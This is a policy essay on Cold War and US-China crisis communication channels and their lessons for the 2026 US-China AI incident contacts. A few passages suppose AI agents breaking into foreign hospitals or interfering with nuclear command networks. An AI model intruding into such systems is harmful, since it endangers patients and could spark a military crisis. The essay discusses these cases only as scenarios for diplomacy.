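Sailors had a more frequent problem. In the 1960s American and Soviet ships and aircraft shadowed each other so closely that accidents followed. In May 1967 the American destroyer Walker collided with Soviet warships on two consecutive days in the Sea of Japan. The Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the US navy secretary and the head of the Soviet navy signed in Moscow in May 1972, set rules that a ship's captain could apply:

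- Keep well clear of the other side's ships, and don't manoeuvre through their formations.
- Don't simulate an attack by pointing guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at a passing ship.
- Don't shine searchlights at another ship's bridge.
- Don't fly aerobatics over ships or drop objects near them.
- Warn mariners three to five days before dangerous exercises.

The 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement set no minimum distance and did not cover submerged submarines. Naval officers from both countries met every year, away from the press, to review the past year's incidents using photographs and logs. The reviews continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and after Soviet fighters shot down a Korean airliner in 1983. The Soviet side postponed the 1985 meeting because the Pentagon had cut back its social programme after a Soviet sentry killed an American officer in East Germany,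 but the meetings later resumed.

John Lehman, the US navy secretary, said in 1985 that incidents were far less frequent than in the 1960s and early 1970s. The political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones came to a similar conclusion that year in *A Quiet Success for Arms Control*. The navies published few figures, so outsiders can't properly compare the periods before and after the agreement. Relations were also better in the agreement's first years, which could explain some of the drop. Lehman's remark is still useful evidence because he made it after relations had been poor for more than five years.

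Some accidents still happened. An American destroyer and a Soviet frigate collided in the Arabian Sea in 1983, and a Soviet submarine ran into the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk in 1984. In 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea, in waters the Soviet Union claimed as its own. The agreement covers only the high seas, so it did not settle what foreign warships could do in waters a country claimed.

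The third link that lasted grew out of the hotline. In 1987 the two countries agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, one in the US State Department and one in the Soviet defence ministry, according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). The centres are staffed day and night, and most of their messages are routine. In the first 12 years of New START, the 2010 treaty that limited long-range nuclear weapons, the two sides exchanged more than 25,000 notices, or about six a day. A typical notice reported, in a fixed format, that a missile had left a factory or a bomber had moved to another base.

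### When Moscow stopped sending information

In February 2023, a year after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, President Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START. Russia stopped sending the notifications the treaty required, and the United States stopped sending most of its own that June. The treaty expired in February 2026.

Both governments kept to a separate 1988 agreement to warn each other before launching long-range ballistic missiles. In November 2024 Russia fired a new medium-range missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The agreement did not cover missiles of that range, but American and Russian officials both said Russia had sent a warning through the risk reduction centres shortly before the launch.

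The Kremlin had a selfish reason to keep sending these launch warnings, because an unannounced launch might look like the start of a nuclear attack. The treaty's notices about bombers and factories mostly served American analysts, so Russia could withhold them to show displeasure over Ukraine with little harm to itself. The same two message centres carried both kinds of notice, so professional staff and years of practice can't explain why only one kind continued.

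The Vienna Document, the successor to the Helsinki and Stockholm rules, declined more slowly. It requires states to give 42 days' notice of exercises with at least 9,000 troops and to invite observers to those with at least 13,000. Russia increasingly held surprise drills, which are exempt from advance notice, and reported figures that other governments doubted. For its Zapad exercise with Belarus in 2017, it declared 12,700 troops, just below the threshold for observers, while Western estimates were several times that. Russia also blocked proposals to update the rules.

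Under the Vienna Document, a state that sees unusual troop movements may demand an explanation within 48 hours. Ukraine did so in February 2022, as Russian forces gathered on its border. Russia gave no explanation and invaded less than two weeks later. In 2023 it announced that it would stop sharing information about its forces. War on the Rocks argues that such breaches can provide early warning because they depart from the behaviour both sides expect. Satellites had already shown the troops, so Russia's silence confirmed a danger Ukraine already knew about.

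### Unanswered calls to Beijing

The United States and China agreed on a telephone link between their presidents in 1998, one for defence in 2008 and one for cybercrime in 2016. *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) compares how China has responded in a series of crises.

| Year | Crisis | What happened to contact |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | American aircraft bomb the Chinese embassy in Belgrade | President Jiang Zemin refuses President Clinton's call for several days and suspends military contacts |
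| 2001 | an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collide | the foreign ministry takes 12 hours to answer the US ambassador |
| 2016 | a Chinese ship seizes an American underwater drone | the ship acknowledges American radio messages but ignores their request; nobody seems to use the defence line |
| 2020 | Beijing fears that President Trump will provoke a crisis before the election | General Mark Milley reaches his counterpart over the defence line and reassures him |
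| 2022 | Nancy Pelosi, Speaker of the House of Representatives, visits Taiwan | Milley and the defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, can't reach their counterparts |
| 2023 | the US shoots down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the country | the Chinese defence minister refuses Austin's call |

Freeman and McFarland think Chinese leaders see crisis lines as "seatbelts for speeders", which encourage American forces to take risks near China because they can explain themselves afterwards. Chinese strategists also describe crises as chances to show resolve and gain leverage, which a quick reassuring call might waste.

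Chinese officers may have to wait for permission to talk in a crisis, and a second telephone would not shorten that wait. The Hawaii research institute Pacific Forum (2022) reports that they can speak to foreign militaries in a crisis only after civilian party leaders have approved what they will say. Freeman and McFarland say that agreeing on a response can take days or longer, and that lower-level officials who spoke up earlier would risk accusations of foreign influence.

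Unlike the American and Soviet navies, the United States and China have not protected their regular maritime safety talks from political disputes. The talks began under a 1998 agreement, and China cancelled them in August 2022 to protest against Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. The officers did not meet again until April 2024. Godek and Elmgren modelled their proposed AI body on these talks, so it might be just as easy to cancel. China also suspended climate talks that August, although both governments called climate change a shared danger. Supporters of AI contacts often say that shared danger will keep those contacts going.

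American and Chinese diplomats once kept up regular talks when relations were far worse. Their ambassadors met from 1955, first in Geneva and later in Warsaw, while Washington did not recognise the Chinese government and President Eisenhower repeatedly threatened it with nuclear weapons. Freeman and McFarland write that the meetings may have been little more than "structured shouting matches", but observers credit the talks with reducing the risk of war at several moments. In June 1962 the American ambassador in Warsaw told his Chinese counterpart that the United States would not support an attack on the mainland from Taiwan, which Beijing feared. The meetings had a low profile, so neither government gained much publicity by walking out.

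### Do such measures reduce conflict?

Famous cases can mislead, because people remember the hotline's use in 1967 and forget the lines that made no difference. There seems to be no good statistical test of whether hotlines and notification rules prevent conflict between rivals at peace. Simon and Simon found in 2017 that no scholar had studied the hotline's role in any crisis, let alone compared it with other lines.

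These measures are hard to evaluate, mainly because governments adopt them when relations are already improving. The talks that led to the US-China presidential line, for example, followed the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1996. Freeman and McFarland find the same pattern after other crises, because China treats negotiating a new line as a way to repair relations. A researcher who counted incidents before and after each agreement would therefore be comparing a crisis with the calmer period after it, and would usually find fewer incidents even if nobody ever used the line.

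The closest well-known study is *Scraps of Paper?* (2003), in which the political scientist Page Fortna examined how long peace lasted after ceasefires between states since the Second World War. She allowed for conditions that affect the chance of peace regardless of the agreement, including how clearly one side had won, how deadly the war was and how strong the two sides were. Peace still tended to last longer under stronger agreements. The measures that mattered most were demilitarised zones, peacekeepers, explicit guarantees by outside powers and joint commissions to settle disputes.

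That list does not include hotlines or notices of troop movements. The joint commissions most resemble the yearly naval reviews. Fortna's controls address part of the objection about timing, but they can't measure whether leaders had privately decided they wanted peace. Her cases also involve former enemies at a border, a situation very different from that of two countries whose companies train AI models.

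Marie-France Desjardins was more sceptical. In *Rethinking Confidence-Building Measures* (1996), she warned that supporters oversell the process. Negotiators may come to treat another agreement as the achievement, whether or not it changes anyone's behaviour. The long list of US-China communication lines fits her warning.

### What the lasting links had in common

The Incidents at Sea reviews and the risk reduction centres each dealt with a narrow subject and kept people who knew the work in contact during quiet times. Diplomats also kept both mostly separate from bargaining over other subjects. These features probably helped, but the US-China defence line shows that some of them aren't enough. Pacific Forum reports that officers used that line regularly for routine business, but apparently not when China seized the drone in 2016. Regular use keeps staff and equipment ready, but officers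 still need permission to speak.

Analysts also disagree about routine use. In *A Crisis in Communication*, Chen (2023) wants the US-China hotline reserved for true emergencies. In *Trusting through the Moscow-Washington hotline*, Simon and Simon argue that leaders who use a line privately and only for crises can trust each other during the exchange, because using it shows that the matter is serious. Daily traffic would weaken that signal. Emergency and routine use are compatible if leaders and technical staff have separate lines. The Soviet Union and the United States ended up with both, a hotline for presidents and message centres for officials.

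The sources also disagree about whether hotlines depend on trust. Chen thinks Washington and Beijing need a foundation of trust before their lines will work reliably, and Miller cites a similar view that each side must trust the person at the other end. Simon and Simon think a hotline is most useful when leaders haven't developed personal trust. The 1967 war supports their view, since Johnson and Kosygin exchanged all 20 messages before they had met, though they had a working line and the authority to answer at once.

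Contact also seems more durable when the side that breaks it off would hurt itself. Russia still warned Washington of missile launches for its own protection. In 2020 Beijing took Milley's call because it feared an attack and wanted reassurance that none was coming. In the balloon crisis, by contrast, China's own balloon had caused the dispute, and its leaders had little to gain from an American explanation.

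If this pattern holds for AI, Beijing would be fairly likely to answer when an American agent had broken into a Chinese hospital, because it would want to know whether an attack was under way. It would be less likely to answer when a Chinese model had broken into an American hospital. Washington could also be tempted to stay silent when an American company was at fault, since its lawyers would prefer that. Neither government can know in advance whether it will be making the call or receiving it, which is the best argument for agreeing now on a duty to reply.

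### The AI contacts of 2026

The contacts that Washington and Beijing set up in 2026 have few of these features and depend heavily on two people, Trump and Xi. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that they would "never have a problem" while both were in charge, NDTV reported. Trump has two years left in office, and contacts that rest on his friendship with Xi may not outlast his term. The Biden administration's AI dialogue did not survive a change of president, even though the two countries had no particular crisis over AI at the time.

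The subject is broad because neither government has publicly defined an AI incident. The investor Stephen Wu asked in The Straits Times whether the term includes a stolen model or a market crash, and who will be at each end of the line. A Soviet captain knew he was not supposed to point his guns at an American ship, but an official in Beijing or Washington who sees an AI agent in a foreign network has no comparable rule.

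The AI talks are also tied to trade, because the same officials lead both and Bessent's Treasury helped write November's rule on remote access to chips. The link helps in some ways, since Bessent can reach Trump quickly and each side has reasons to keep the trade talks going. But it also gives Beijing an easy way to retaliate against a new export control by cancelling the AI talks, as it cancelled military and climate talks in response to Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. In July 2024 China also suspended nuclear arms control talks because of American weapons sales to Taiwan.

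There will be plenty of occasions for such a quarrel. Democrats in the Congress that takes office in January are signalling that they will push for stricter chip controls, an analyst at the International Crisis Group told NDTV. The trade truce also expires that month.

The contacts have passed a mild test, because the Shenzhen summit went ahead despite the new chip rule and the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive over an alleged affair with a suspected Chinese spy. But both leaders wanted the summit to succeed, and the incident channel was not tested because it was not yet in service. Trade now has a more formal institution than the AI contacts do. The two countries' new Board of Trade held its first meeting by video on 13 November and planned a working group on agriculture, according to The Straits Times.

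Hotlines can also be too slow. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports that American and Chinese experts, whose dialogue helps inform official talks, warn that an AI system that interfered with a nuclear command network could leave a government only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked. Johnson took 70 minutes to answer Kosygin in 1967, even though their hotline had few other obstacles. China's party leaders may need days to reply. The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis* summarises the experts' other proposals, which include putting nuclear systems off limits and requiring human control over serious cyberattacks. Those rules would help more than a hotline in the first few minutes because they would already apply.

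### Can a thin channel grow?

The researcher Christopher LaRoche argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists on 15 November 2026 that an AI hotline could be "a step in the right direction". His reason, quoted in The Straits Times, is that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

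The record mostly supports this modest claim. Johnson's message about the Liberty and Milley's call in 2020 were both assurances of this kind, and both seem to have worked. LaRoche shows that the two governments need a way to reassure each other, but not that Beijing will answer a call.

Others expect a first link to lead to more. *Il freno d'emergenza dell'Ia*, an opinion piece in the Italian newspaper il Giornale, points out that Washington and Moscow signed the treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere on 5 August 1963, less than seven weeks after agreeing on the hotline. But the hotline opened 25 days after the signing, so it can't have helped with the treaty by carrying messages. More likely, both agreements came from the fright of the missile crisis. The risk reduction centres are a better example of one link leading to another, but they came 24 years after the hotline.

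Growth has been slower still between the United States and China. The Lima statement on nuclear decisions took a year of "grinding diplomacy", according to CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026). The two countries have added hotlines since 1998 without making the earlier ones reliable. In *Avoiding the Abyss* (2024), Swaine thinks they need much more than a hotline, including manuals and guidelines that teach officials how the other side behaves in a crisis.

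A thin channel is therefore worth having, mainly because it requires so little, but neither government should plan on it working during a confrontation over Taiwan. It would be dangerous for American officials to take an unanswered message as proof of an attack. China has so often stayed silent in crises it did not want to escalate that its silence is very weak evidence of its intentions.

Freeman and McFarland suggest ways to make contact harder to cut off. Low-profile meetings between designated officials could continue as the ambassadors' talks did. A non-partisan coordinator attached to the US National Security Council could stay on when presidents change. A text line could let a junior Chinese officer confirm receipt of a message without answering it, so Washington would at least know that someone had read it.

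Unofficial meetings may hold up even better. Chinese worries reached the Pentagon through such meetings before Milley's call in 2020, and Xiao and colleagues report that American and Chinese experts have quietly kept discussing AI risks as relations worsened. The US government has made these exchanges harder by closing the US Institute of Peace, which used to support them.

These contacts cannot replace an answer from someone with authority, but they could keep officials and experts in touch until that answer comes. The trade truce may provide an early test. If it lapses in January and the AI delegations still meet on schedule, that will be better evidence than the three friendly summits of 2026 that the contacts can last when relations worsen.
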